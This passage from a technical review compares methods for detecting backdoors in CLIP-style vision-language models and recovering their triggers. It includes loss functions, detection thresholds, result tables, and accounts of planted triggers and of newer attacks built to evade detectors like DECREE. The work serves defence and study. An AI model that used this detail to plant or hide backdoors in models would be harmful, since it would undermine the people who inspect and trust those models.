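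Sun and colleagues set τ to 0.07, which corresponds to a logit scale of about 14. This makes the loss much harder to satisfy than CLIP's own classification. Across the example's three prompts, trigger B gives the banana only 49% of the probability at this temperature, compared with 98% at a scale of 100. The search therefore keeps widening the gap after CLIP has already changed its answer. The drawback is that less similar prompts have more influence. The cat prompt gets 24% and the dog prompt 27%, so the search pushes away from the cat prompt almost as strongly as from the dog prompt.

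The second term holds the embedding near its original position:

$$L_{\text{emb}} = \lVert z(x') - z(x)\rVert_2$$

It is meant to stop the trigger from moving images too far towards the target text and distorting the structure of the embedding space. This opposes the alignment term, but the two are compatible to some extent because small changes in similarity are enough. Raising the similarity with one text from 0.18 to 0.24 requires turning the embedding by only about 3.5 degrees.

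It's less clear that real triggers disturb the embedding this little. Carlini and Terzis's patch made the embeddings of unrelated images so similar that it must have moved them a long way. The preservation term therefore favours triggers that disturb the embedding less than some planted ones do, although its weight is only a tenth of the alignment term's.

The third term keeps the picture looking the same:

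$$L_{\text{sim}} = 1 - \text{SSIM}(x', x)$$

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. Sun and colleagues include it because an attacker wants the triggered picture to resemble the original. It mainly limits changes that spread across the image. The BadNets trigger in their tests is a 16 × 16 pixel patch that covers about half a percent of a 224 × 224 image, so it barely lowers the SSIM, no matter how conspicuous it is.

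The last term, $L_{\text{mask}} = \lVert m\rVert_1$, limits the trigger's size, as in Neural Cleanse. Sun and colleagues add it because a picture can resemble the original overall and still contain a visible trigger. Unlike Neural Cleanse, InverTune keeps all four weights fixed during the search.

### Beating the strongest rival within a pixel bound

Jindal and colleagues drop the mask. Their method, CLIP-Inspector, adds a single perturbation δ to every image and solves

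$$\min_{\delta}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\,l_t(x+\delta) - \max_{j\neq t} l_j(x+\delta)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

where D is the set of images and $l_j$ is the score of class j. The expression in brackets is the margin from the example. For each image, the search raises the target's score and lowers that of whichever other class is currently the highest.

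Jindal and colleagues define the scores as cosine similarities, but they report an average loss of −8.2 for one backdoored model. Two cosines can't differ by more than 2, so they must have multiplied the scores by the logit scale. At a scale of 100, this loss corresponds to an average similarity margin of about 0.08, twice that of trigger B.

The bound lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. The search clips δ back into this range after every update, so it needs no size penalty and there is no λ to tune.

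Jindal and colleagues chose this design because they were looking for BadCLIP-Prompt, whose trigger is faint noise over the whole image with the same bound of 4/255. An L1 penalty on a mask suits such a trigger badly because it tends to produce a few pixels with extreme values rather than a small change everywhere.

The bound also changes what counts as evidence of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse requires a nearly perfect success rate and then measures how large the trigger had to be. On a clean prompt-tuned CLIP, it found a pattern that succeeded 99.6% of the time for one class, but the mask had a norm of about 9,900, equivalent to covering a fifth of the image. CLIP-Inspector fixes the largest permitted change and measures how often the trigger succeeds. On one clean model, its pattern for one class succeeded only 7.5% of the time.

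A bounded perturbation often can't reproduce the attacker's trigger. In Jindal and colleagues' experiments, the Blended trigger changed pixel values by at least 40/255, ten times the search's limit. Pictures with this trigger had an average SSIM of 0.51 with the originals, compared with 0.93 for pictures with the recovered pattern. Across all four attacks tested, the recovered patterns averaged between 0.93 and 0.94, even though the real triggers ranged from 0.51 to more than 0.99. The recovered pattern's visibility therefore depends on the bound, and an inspector can infer almost nothing from it about how visible the planted trigger was.

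In the prompt-tuned models that BadCLIP-Prompt attacks, the text embeddings also depend on the image, so the score is

$$l_j(x+\delta) = \text{sim}\big(f_I(x+\delta),\, f_T(\{h(x+\delta), c_j\})\big)$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text encoders, h is the small network that adapts the prompts to each image, and $c_j$ is the name of class j. The perturbation now changes both sides of the comparison, and the gradient has to pass through the small network and the text encoder as well as the image encoder. If an inspector computed the text embeddings once from clean images and froze them, the gradient would miss most of the backdoor's effect. The same search also runs on ordinary CLIP models, where the text embeddings really are fixed.

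### Which loss recovers the better trigger?

Jindal and colleagues compared three losses under otherwise identical conditions, with the same images, pixel bound and number of steps. They used models with a BadCLIP-Prompt backdoor on four datasets, where the attacker's own trigger succeeded about 99% of the time. The recovered triggers did as follows:

| Loss | Mean ASR for the backdoor's target (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Mean ASR for other classes (%) |
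|---|---|---|---|
| Target's score alone | 77.66 | 26.96 | 5.37 |
| Cross-entropy | 81.45 | 13.48 | 5.26 |
| Margin | 91.09 | 8.73 | 4.62 |

Optimising the target's score alone, which ignores the rivals, did worst, as the example suggests, and its results varied the most. But it still recovered triggers that worked more than three quarters of the time.

It's less obvious why the margin beat the cross-entropy, since both prefer trigger B to trigger A. Jindal and colleagues credit the focus on the strongest rival, which directs the gradient to the pair of classes that matters. But at a logit scale of 100, the cross-entropy already puts most of its weight on that rival. Another difference is that the cross-entropy levels off. Its gradient with respect to the target's similarity is

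$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_t} = -\alpha(1-p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target. For an image that already gives the target 98%, this is only 2% of its maximum size. The margin loss keeps pushing such an image just as hard as any other, which may leave more room for error when the trigger meets new images. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison covers one attack and four datasets, and the gap between the margin and the cross-entropy is smaller than the cross-entropy's standard deviation. It includes only bounded perturbations, so it is still unknown whether a margin would improve a search with a mask and pattern, such as InverTune's.

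### Where the search starts

The starting values of the mask and pattern matter because each affects the other's gradient. The gradient for the pattern is proportional to the mask, so if the mask starts at 0, the pattern can't improve. The gradient for the mask is proportional to the difference between the pattern and the image. Zhu and colleagues start every value of both at 0.5, which amounts to laying a half-transparent grey sheet over the picture, so the search can change both from the first step.

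CLIP-Inspector starts from random noise drawn uniformly from the permitted range. It uses Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the size of each update, with a step size of 0.1. The bound of 4/255 is only about 0.016 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the first updates probably push most of the values in δ straight to one limit or the other. If so, the search mostly determines whether each value should go up or down, which could help explain why it needs so few steps.

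Different random starts can still lead to different patterns, as they did with Neural Cleanse. But an inspector who knows the target text has only one target to search for, so it is practical to run the optimisation several times.

### How many images and steps?

By default, CLIP-Inspector makes one pass through 1,000 images in batches of 32, which gives about 32 steps. Jindal and colleagues varied the number of images and the batch size on BadCLIP-Prompt models for ten datasets. Because the search makes only one pass, both changes also affect the number of steps:

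| Images | Batch size | Approximate steps | Mean ASR of recovered trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 4 | 60 |
| 500 | 32 | 16 | 89.2 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 16 | 88.5 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 | 95.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 75.9 |

The ASR falls from about 95% to 60% when the number of images drops from 1,000 to 100, but the search also takes fewer steps. Searches with 500 images in batches of 32 and 1,000 images in batches of 64 both take about 16 steps, and they gave nearly the same average ASR. Much of the loss from halving the number of images may therefore come from stopping earlier. With 100 images the search takes only about four steps, so we can't tell from that result how well 100 images would do over several passes. Jindal and colleagues found that extra passes made little difference with the full 1,000 images.

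A thousand updates that each used one image did worse than 16 that used larger batches. The pattern has to work on all images, and a single image gives only a noisy estimate of how to change it.

The success rate also differs greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet, 100 images were enough for a success rate of 100%. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, the rate was 1% with 100 images, 53% with 500 and 84% with 1,000. An inspector who tried the method only on ImageNet would badly underestimate how many images and steps it can need.

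The content of the images matters less. The default images come from Open Images, a large public collection, and none belongs to a candidate class. Using images from the model's own task instead raised the average ASR only from 95.3% to 98.6%, although on UCF101 it rose from 84% to 99%. Unrelated images work because the trigger is supposed to override whatever the image contains.

Measuring the ASR only on unrelated images may overstate how well a trigger works on pictures from the model's actual task. A street scene matches nothing in a list of pet breeds, so the target's strongest competing label will usually score lower than it would for a clear photograph of a beagle.

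InverTune uses far more data, 50,000 ImageNet images, and takes about an hour to recover one trigger on a single consumer graphics card. CLIP-Inspector searches 50 classes for triggers in less than an hour on a faster card. The two methods have different aims, since InverTune needs a trigger good enough to repair the model with. Nobody has shown that this requires all 50,000 images.

### How exact must the text be?

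A classifier's label is one item on a list, but a text target can take many forms. "Banana", "a photo of a banana" and "a monkey eating a banana" have different embeddings, and the inspector has to choose one.

Attackers often use several wordings for the same target. Sun and colleagues drew the captions for their poisoned images at random from 131 that mention mushrooms. Training on these image-caption pairs should associate the trigger with what the captions have in common, so an ordinary prompt such as "a photo of a mushroom" is a reasonable target for the search. An inspector who is unsure of the wording can also average the embeddings of several phrasings, as Radford and colleagues did to make zero-shot classification more accurate.

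If the training data repeated one caption word for word, the full caption is the better choice. Huang and colleagues worked with a repeated caption about a birthday cake and added the whole sentence to the ImageNet classes when they tested their trigger.

Sun and colleagues also tested what happens if the inspector gets the target wrong. In a CLIP model with a BadCLIP-Dual backdoor for "mushroom", they ran the inversion for several other labels and used each recovered trigger to repair the model. They then measured how often the attacker's trigger still worked:

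| Label used for the search | ASR after repair (%) |
|---|---|
| No repair | 98.36 |
| Mushroom | 0.49 |
| Agaric (a kind of mushroom) | 0.97 |
| Maillot (a swimsuit) | 49.38 |
| Cardigan | 57.56 |
| Bee | 78.88 |

A near-synonym worked almost as well as the true target, presumably because its text embedding is close to the target's and the search finds the same backdoor. Using an unrelated label left most of the backdoor in place. The experiment covers only one backdoored model and measures the repair, not the recovered trigger. The results suggest that the inspector needs to know roughly what the attacker's words refer to, but not the exact words.

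## How can an inspector search when the target text is unknown?

The most direct approach is to run the search once for every possible target, as Neural Cleanse does for a classifier's classes. Zhu and colleagues report that this takes over 10 hours for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, or about 36 seconds per class. At the same rate, scanning all 49,152 entries in the vocabulary of CLIP's text encoder would take about 20 days.

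On the prompt-tuned models of Jindal and colleagues, scanning 50 classes took Neural Cleanse six hours, Pixel Backdoor eight hours and CLIP-Inspector just under one hour. Even at CLIP-Inspector's speed, scanning the whole vocabulary would take up to 41 days.

The vocabulary isn't a complete list of targets either. Its entries are words and fragments of words, and a target can combine several of them. There are 2.4 billion possible pairs alone. Testing more targets also produces more false alarms. At the rate estimated earlier for Neural Cleanse, 49,152 harmless targets would produce about 1,100.

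A short list of candidate targets takes less computation to search but can leave out the real one. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image encoder, using a picture of the house-number digit "one" as the target. They built three classifiers on this encoder and ran Neural Cleanse on each. The classifier of house-number digits, which had the target among its classes, had an anomaly index of 2.18, just enough to flag it. The classifiers of everyday objects and traffic signs, which did not include the target, had indices of only 1.23 and 1.49.

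### Optimising the text along with the trigger

SEER, the method of Zhu and colleagues, treats the target as one more unknown in the optimisation. Gradient descent can't gradually change one word into another, but it can move a vector through the embedding space. SEER therefore optimises a mask m, a pattern and a free vector F, which stands for the embedding of the unknown target text:

$$L = (1 - S) + \lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert F - F_0\rVert_2$$

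Here S is the average cosine similarity between F and the embeddings of images that carry the candidate trigger. The second term keeps the mask small, and the third keeps F near its starting point $F_0$, the average embedding of all 49,152 vocabulary entries. Zhu and colleagues found that random starting points often left the search stuck in local minima.

After each update, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to F. In a model with a backdoor for "airplanes", that word rose from rank 34,662 to first after one update, and related words filled much of the top 20. In the clean version of the model, the top words were less related to each other and kept changing.

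The verdict depends on the similarity at the end of the search, which SEER converts into an anomaly index:

$$AI = -\log(1 - S)$$

The logarithm spreads out values close to 1. With natural logarithms, which fit the reported numbers, a similarity of 0.90 gives an index of 2.3, 0.95 gives 3.0 and 0.98 gives 3.9. SEER classifies a model as backdoored if its index is above 3.

These similarities are surprisingly high, given that images with the real trigger had a similarity of only about 0.25 with the real target text in the BadCLIP-Dual model of Sun and colleagues. The optimised vector F has therefore probably moved well away from the embedding of any actual text, and is useful mainly because the target word is still the word nearest to it.

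Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned 50 backdoored and 50 clean CLIP models. Each row of the table covers ten of each:

| Attack | Image encoder | Target | Backdoors detected | Target text found | Mean index, clean | Mean index, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ResNet-101 | beagle | 10 | 10 | 2.35 | 3.86 |
| BadNets | ViT-B/16 | basketball | 10 | 10 | 2.63 | 4.20 |
| Blended | ViT-B/32 | bird | 10 | 10 | 1.65 | 3.86 |
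| Patch in random places | ResNet-50x16 | tent | 8 | 8 | 1.78 | 4.34 |
| BadEncoder | ResNet-50 | stop | 8 | 7 | 2.32 | 3.25 |

SEER detected 46 of the 50 backdoored models, found the target text in 45 and flagged none of the clean ones. But Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 after seeing that it separated most of these same models. That choice partly explains the lack of false alarms, and a new set of clean models could well produce some. The margin is also small, as the BadEncoder models averaged only 3.25, just above the threshold.

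Further tests used the same threshold on single models with other backdoors. SEER detected white squares of every size from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32 pixels, though for one size it ranked "nba" first and the true target, "basketball", second. It also detected backdoors with the targets "%", "enthusiastic", "stop sign" and "on a table", although it returned only "stop" and "table" for the two phrases. In a model with eight triggers for eight different targets, it found one of the targets. These tests support SEER's ability to detect backdoors but provide little evidence about false alarms.

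A SEER search takes less than ten minutes for a ViT-B/16 model on a P100, an older graphics card, though Zhu and colleagues repeated it five times for each model. It needs 5,000 clean images without labels. These came from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs that also supplied training data for the models, so the experiments don't show how well SEER works with unrelated images. More recent work by Sun and colleagues and by Jindal and colleagues doesn't fill this gap, because neither group ran SEER on its models.

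### Letting an adversarial perturbation find the target

InverTune identifies the target before it starts to reconstruct the trigger. It computes a universal adversarial perturbation, which only has to make the model wrong, and looks at which wrong answer becomes most common. Sun and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert \le \delta}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\max_{k\neq y} s_k(x+r) - s_y(x+r)\Big]$$

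where r is the perturbation, δ limits its size, D is a set of images and y is the correct class of image x. CLIP-Inspector also optimises a margin, but it fixes the class that should win. Here any wrong class will do.

InverTune then compares the model's predictions on the same images with and without the perturbation. If $P_{\text{adv}}(y)$ and $P_{\text{clean}}(y)$ are the shares of images assigned to class y, the suspected target is

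$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\big[P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big]$$

Subtracting the clean share prevents a class from looking suspicious just because the model predicts it often.

The method assumes that a backdoor makes images especially easy to push in one direction in the embedding space. A search for any error should then drift in that direction, even if it never finds the trigger itself. Sun and colleagues state this as a theorem, but they assume that the backdoor's direction is the most efficient way to raise an image's similarity to a wrong text. That is close to assuming the conclusion, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

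They tested it on the six attacks introduced earlier, with 50,000 images and "mushroom" as the target. The table gives the two classes whose share of predictions rose most:

| Attack | Rise for "mushroom" (points) | Runner-up | Rise for runner-up (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 39.93 | echidna | 23.28 |
| Blended | 61.06 | doormat | 4.76 |
| SIG | 37.40 | agaric | 17.59 |
| WaNet | 26.38 | agaric | 25.99 |
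| BadEncoder | 4.20 | pillow | 0.58 |
| BadCLIP-Dual | 97.23 | agaric | 2.13 |

InverTune picked the right class in all six models, but only BadCLIP-Dual gave a nearly unanimous result. The BadCLIP-Dual trigger is partly an adversarial pattern, which may be why an adversarial search finds the backdoor easily. With WaNet, "mushroom" beat "agaric" by less than half a point. Choosing "agaric" might not have mattered much, since it worked almost as well as the true target when Sun and colleagues used it to repair the BadCLIP-Dual model. The BadNets result is more worrying because "echidna" rose by 23 points without any obvious connection to the backdoor.

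The method also ranked "mushroom" and "lemon" first and second in a model with two BadCLIP-Dual backdoors, one for each class. It failed when only 0.01% of the training pairs, about 50 images, carried the trigger. But the backdoor barely worked at that rate, since the attacker's own trigger succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

Some class always has the largest rise, so the formula produces a suspect even if the model is clean. When Sun and colleagues ran InverTune on a clean CLIP, the class with the largest rise changed from run to run, for example from "wool" to "desktop computer". The triggers it recovered for these two classes worked on less than 0.2% of images. Sun and colleagues suggest that this difference between clean and backdoored models could help with detection, but they don't turn it into a test with a threshold or an error rate.

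InverTune doesn't search for a trigger for each class separately, but it still needs a list of candidate classes. Sun and colleagues use the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They argue that these cover most practical cases, and that WordNet, a database of how word meanings relate, would link an unlisted target to a similar class on the list. Their evidence is the pair "mushroom" and "agaric", but both are on the list. The argument is plausible for a breed of dog or a type of vehicle, but it's hard to see which ImageNet class would stand in for "enthusiastic" or for a whole caption.

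On one consumer graphics card, computing the perturbation takes about 20 minutes and identifying the target takes another 30. Sun and colleagues say their work is the first to identify a backdoor's target label in this kind of model, although SEER had already recovered target words in 2024.

### Looking for a trigger that makes all images alike

DECREE, the method of Feng and colleagues, needs no target text. It relies on Carlini and Terzis's observation that images with the trigger cluster together. Feng and colleagues measured this clustering on 1,024 small pictures from CIFAR-10. Adding the trigger raised the average similarity between two pictures from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder, and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

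DECREE searches for the smallest trigger that has this effect. With m again marking where the pattern overwrites the image, it solves

$$\min_{m,\,\text{pattern}}\; \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} z(x'_p)\cdot z(x'_q) > 0.99$$

where N is the number of images in a batch and $z(x'_p)$ is the embedding of image p with the candidate trigger. No text appears in this formula, and the search needs only the image encoder.

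A large enough trigger can make any encoder's outputs alike, for instance by covering the whole of every picture. DECREE therefore classifies an encoder by the size of the trigger it finds. It divides the norm of the mask by the largest possible norm, which gives a score between 0 and 1 called $PL^1$. An encoder that scores below 0.1 is treated as backdoored. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that threshold corresponds to an opaque square of about 71 × 71 pixels. A 16 × 16 patch like the BadNets trigger scores 0.005.

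DECREE is more closely related to SEER than it looks. Suppose SEER had no penalty on moving F. The best F would then be the average direction of the triggered images' embeddings, and a short calculation shows that

$$S^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} z(x'_p)\cdot z(x'_q)$$

Maximising the similarity to a free vector is therefore the same as making the images alike. The penalty that holds F near the vocabulary's average and the ranking of words tie SEER's search to language. DECREE judges an encoder by the size of the trigger needed to reach a fixed similarity, while SEER penalises the trigger's size and judges the encoder by the similarity reached.

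Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, all with ResNet architectures. Most had learned from images alone, but some came from CLIP. The attacker's target was either a picture or a set of captions:

| Encoder's training data | Type of target | Backdoored encoders detected | Clean encoders flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Picture | 225 of 225 | 2 of 75 |
| ImageNet | Picture | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
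| CLIP's image-text pairs | Picture | 36 of 36 | 0 of 12 |
| CLIP's image-text pairs | Text | 33 of 36 | 0 of 12 |

The last row matters most for vision-language encoders, and it contains all three missed backdoors. Feng and colleagues explain that a text target usually consists of several captions, such as "a picture of truck" and "a nice photo of truck". The captions have slightly different embeddings, so the triggered images are less tightly packed. A slightly higher threshold would have separated the three missed encoders too, but an inspector would have to know that in advance.

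The overall detection rate of 99% also reflects Feng and colleagues' decision to include only encoders with strong backdoors. For picture targets, for example, the trigger had to succeed at least 99% of the time in a classifier built on the encoder, though an attacker might accept a lower success rate.

DECREE runs only one search per encoder, which took 15 to 20 seconds on the CIFAR-10 encoders. Neural Cleanse and ABS took two to ten minutes, plus the time to train a classifier for them to scan. DECREE also doesn't need the encoder's own training data. It could still separate clean from backdoored CIFAR-10 encoders when Feng and colleagues gave it images from another dataset.

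Researchers still use DECREE as a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reimplements it with the same two thresholds and turns the similarity constraint into a penalty that applies whenever the average similarity falls below 0.99. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) tried it on two much larger encoders, a CLIP ViT-L and an EVA ViT-G. DECREE flagged the BadEncoder versions of both, with scores below 0.1, but missed a newer attack designed to avoid detection, which scored 0.220 and 0.498.

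In that test, DECREE's success on EVA is better evidence that the method works than its success on CLIP. The EVA backdoor worked about 99% of the time, and DECREE still detected it. BadEncoder had damaged the CLIP encoder so badly that clean images had a similarity of only about 0.55 with their original embeddings, and the trigger produced the attacker's chosen caption only about 2% of the time.

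### When the text carries part of the trigger

In the attacks described so far, the text is only the target. In a model that takes an image and a question, an attacker can also put a trigger in the question. A model with a dual-key backdoor gives the attacker's answer only if the image contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. An inspector who searches for the patch alone may find nothing, because the patch has no effect without the word.

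Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, search for both parts together. They study visual question answering models that choose an answer from a fixed list. An object detector first finds 36 regions in the image and describes each with a feature vector. A second network then combines these vectors with the question. Sur and colleagues assume that the detector is clean and the backdoor is in the second network.

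For the text, TIJO puts one extra word at the start of every question. Since words are discrete, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would lower the loss most:

$$\min_{w}\; \big[e(w) - e(w_{\text{now}})\big]^{\top}\, \nabla L$$

where e(w) is the embedding of a word w in the model's vocabulary, $w_{\text{now}}$ is the current word and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding. This requires one dot product per vocabulary entry, which is much cheaper than running the model on each one.

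For the image, TIJO optimises a feature vector and adds it to all 36 regions that the object detector selects. Adding it to only one region made backdoor detection much worse. TIJO doesn't optimise a patch of pixels because the object detector might not select a region that contains the patch, and even when Sur and colleagues forced it to, too little of the gradient reached the pixels.

TIJO still enumerates the possible answers, repeating this search for each one on the list and keeping the answer with the lowest loss. A logistic regression, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then uses that loss to classify the inspected model.

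Sur and colleagues tested TIJO on a public collection of question-answering models. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5:

| Method | Word only | Plain patch only | Optimised patch only | Word and patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of weights | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
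| Neural Cleanse | – | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| TABOR | – | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| TIJO, text search only | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| TIJO, image search only | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| TIJO, joint search | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

TABOR almost always detected backdoors that needed only a patch, but did no better than chance when the backdoor also needed a word. Only the joint search worked well on these dual-key backdoors. It is slightly less accurate on optimised patches, presumably because searching for a word as well as a patch also makes it easier to find misleading triggers in clean models. Sur and colleagues found combined triggers that changed the answers of clean models, so they use the loss rather than the trigger's success rate to identify backdoored models. With the success rate, the AUC for dual-key backdoors fell to 0.53.

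The recovered word was exactly right for 95% of the models with only a word trigger and 75.6% of those with a dual-key backdoor. Some misses were close, such as "disease" for "diseases" or "horrifying" for "terrifying", but others were unrelated, such as "nasa" for "stool".

The image half was less useful. When Sur and colleagues tried to turn the recovered features back into a patch, the patch rarely activated the backdoor, averaging a 27% success rate even for the architecture where it worked best. TIJO can therefore help an inspector decide whether a model is backdoored, but it does not give them a picture of the trigger.

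### What each method needs and returns

| Method | List of targets | Other requirements | Verdict | Target | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEER | CLIP's vocabulary | 5,000 clean images | Yes | Nearest word | Mask and pattern |
| InverTune | Class names | 50,000 clean images | No | Class from the list | Mask and pattern, from a separate search |
| DECREE | None | Clean images, possibly from another dataset | Yes | None | Mask and pattern |
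| TIJO | All possible answers | Some clean questions and images; models known to be clean or backdoored | Yes | Answer from the list | Word and image features |

The masks and patterns in the last column aren't equally useful. InverTune optimises its trigger to make the model choose the target over other classes. DECREE's trigger only has to make the embeddings alike, and Feng and colleagues measure its size rather than using it to attack or repair the model. SEER's trigger is between the two. It moves image embeddings towards a vector near the target word, but Zhu and colleagues judge the search by the final similarity and the words it finds, not by how often the trigger changes a prediction.

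SEER and DECREE also assume that the backdoor is in the image encoder, so they would miss BadCLIP-Prompt, which leaves both encoders clean. Jindal and colleagues raise this objection to DECREE and TIJO without running either method. The objection seems mistaken for TIJO, which assumes a clean feature extractor and looks for the backdoor in the rest of the model. TIJO would still need adapting, because it was built for question-answering models with a different structure.

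For a general-purpose CLIP with a backdoor in its image encoder, SEER comes closest to what the inspector needs, since it gives a verdict on whether the model is backdoored and a target word without needing a list of classes. If the result for "agaric" holds more generally, the word doesn't have to be exact, so an inspector could use SEER's top word, such as "nba", as the target in InverTune's trigger search. Neither paper tests this combination.

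## How well do recovered triggers work on deliberately backdoored encoders?

When researchers plant a backdoor themselves, they know the trigger and can compare it with the one a search recovers, checking how often each works and how similar they look. A stricter test is to repair the model using only the recovered trigger and see whether the planted one stops working.

Most of the evidence for CLIP comes from InverTune. Sun and colleagues ran it on the six backdoored ResNet-50 CLIP models described earlier, whose target is "mushroom", and measured the attack success rate (ASR) with the same zero-shot ImageNet test.

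### Nearly as effective as the planted triggers

| Attack | Planted trigger | ASR of planted trigger (%) | ASR of recovered trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 16 × 16 patch of noise | 87.73 | 83.73 |
| Blended | Noise over the whole image at 20% strength | 96.35 | 90.21 |
| SIG | Faint stripes over the whole image | 82.57 | 76.38 |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the whole image | 96.18 | 90.81 |
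| BadEncoder | 16 × 16 white patch | 80.13 | 75.58 |
| BadCLIP-Dual | Optimised patch | 98.36 | 89.72 |

The recovered triggers averaged 84.4%, about six points below the planted ones. Since the same search found almost nothing on a clean CLIP, the high rates depend on the backdoor.

Neural Cleanse did slightly better by this measure because it adjusts its penalty until the trigger works on almost every image. InverTune's fixed weights trade some success for a smaller, less visible trigger. When the visual-similarity term was removed, InverTune's trigger for the BadNets model succeeded 90.73% of the time, more often than the planted patch. For BadCLIP-Dual, none of the weights that Sun and colleagues tried gave more than 91.13%, so the search itself may be missing part of that backdoor.

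### How the penalties decide the outcome

InverTune's loss combines a term that pulls images towards the target text with penalties on the shift in the embedding, the visible change and the size of the mask. Sun and colleagues varied one weight at a time. The weight on mask size, normally 0.01, had a large effect on the recovered trigger's ASR (%):

| Attack | Weight 0.005 | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.1 |
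|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.70 | 83.73 | 48.75 | 43.32 |
| Blended | 93.97 | 90.21 | 20.02 | 10.02 |
| SIG | 80.10 | 76.38 | 12.44 | 0.05 |
| WaNet | 92.38 | 90.81 | 30.06 | 20.03 |
| BadEncoder | 77.13 | 75.58 | 65.23 | 62.52 |
| BadCLIP-Dual | 91.13 | 89.72 | 59.86 | 20.83 |

Recovery suffered most on the three attacks that change the whole image. The true BadNets trigger, an opaque 16 × 16 patch, has a mask norm of 256. The true Blended trigger has a mask value of only 0.2 but covers all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so its norm is about 10,035. Its penalty is therefore about 39 times as large.

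The gradient shows why the success rate can collapse suddenly. Let $L_{\text{rest}}$ be the weighted sum of the other three terms and $m_p$ the mask value at pixel p. Once the search has settled, any mask value strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial L_{\text{rest}}}{\partial m_p} = \lambda_4$$

where $\lambda_4$ is the weight on mask size. The left-hand side is the benefit of using slightly more of the pattern at that pixel. If the benefit is smaller than $\lambda_4$ everywhere, the mask shrinks to zero. In a patch, a few hundred pixels share the whole effect and each contributes a lot. In a pattern spread over 50,000 pixels, each contributes very little, so a modest increase in $\lambda_4$ can eliminate nearly all of them at once.

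Area can't be the only factor, because the BadCLIP-Dual trigger is also a patch and its recovered version fell to 20.83%. No mask and pattern can reproduce WaNet's warp exactly, so the search also has to find a substitute, and a heavier penalty leaves fewer of them.

An inspector can't tell from a recovered trigger's low success rate whether the model is clean or the search failed. With the heavier penalty weight of 0.1, the trigger recovered from the SIG model succeeded 0.05% of the time. Triggers recovered from the clean model at the normal weight succeeded 0.06% and 0.17% of the time for the two classes tested. An inspector using the heavier penalty would have found nothing suspicious in the SIG model, even though its planted trigger worked on 82.57% of images.

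The other weights also affect the ASR. For BadCLIP-Dual, doubling the weight on the embedding shift lowered it from 89.72% to 65.08%, and halving the weight on visual similarity lowered it to 69.10%. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the method's sensitivity to these weights as low.

Halving the visual-similarity penalty slightly improved the ASR on the Blended model, to 91.83%, but removing it reduced the ASR to 13.83%. This drop is odd because a lighter penalty should leave the search more room to find an effective trigger. Perhaps the search got stuck in a poor solution, or the result depends heavily on the random start. It's hard to tell because Sun and colleagues give only one figure for each setting. They conclude that every term is necessary, but removing either the similarity penalty or the embedding penalty made the BadNets trigger work better.

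### Same effect, different appearance

Sun and colleagues wanted a pattern that activates the backdoor, whether or not it looks like the attacker's trigger. For the three patch attacks, the search produced something resembling a patch in the lower right corner, where the planted trigger was. The mask starts as random values over the whole image, so landing in the same corner is good evidence that the search found the backdoor and not an unrelated weakness.

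The resemblance is weaker for Blended, SIG and WaNet. In their 2025 preprint, Sun and colleagues wrote that the recovered triggers reproduced the expected patterns over several regions of the image. In the version published at the NDSS security conference in 2026, they described the triggers only as irregular yet distinct. The later description is safer because they did not measure the resemblance in either version. Guo and colleagues did measure it for TABOR, using the F1 score between the recovered and true trigger areas, but nobody has published such a measure for these CLIP models.

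A recovered picture therefore may not show what the attacker's trigger looks like. A patch in one corner may show where the attacker put the trigger. An irregular pattern shows that the model responds to something, but the actual trigger could be stripes, noise or a warp. Searching a dataset for copies of the recovered pattern might find the poisoned images if the pattern is a corner patch, but would probably miss them if it is irregular.

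Equal success rates don't prove that two triggers use the same mechanism. When Wang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the Trojan Attack models, the recovered triggers worked but shared few important neurons with the originals. Sun and colleagues don't report neuron overlap, but in one of their experiments a single recovered trigger activated two backdoors.

In that experiment, one CLIP model had separate BadCLIP-Dual triggers for "mushroom" and "lemon". With the trigger recovered for "mushroom", the model ranked "mushroom" first for 85.56% of images. It ranked "lemon" first for only 3.36%, but in the top three for 77.90%. The trigger had therefore also raised the images' similarity to "lemon", although the search did not optimise for this. The recovered trigger probably acts on a part of the network that both backdoors share.

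### Repairing the model with the recovered trigger

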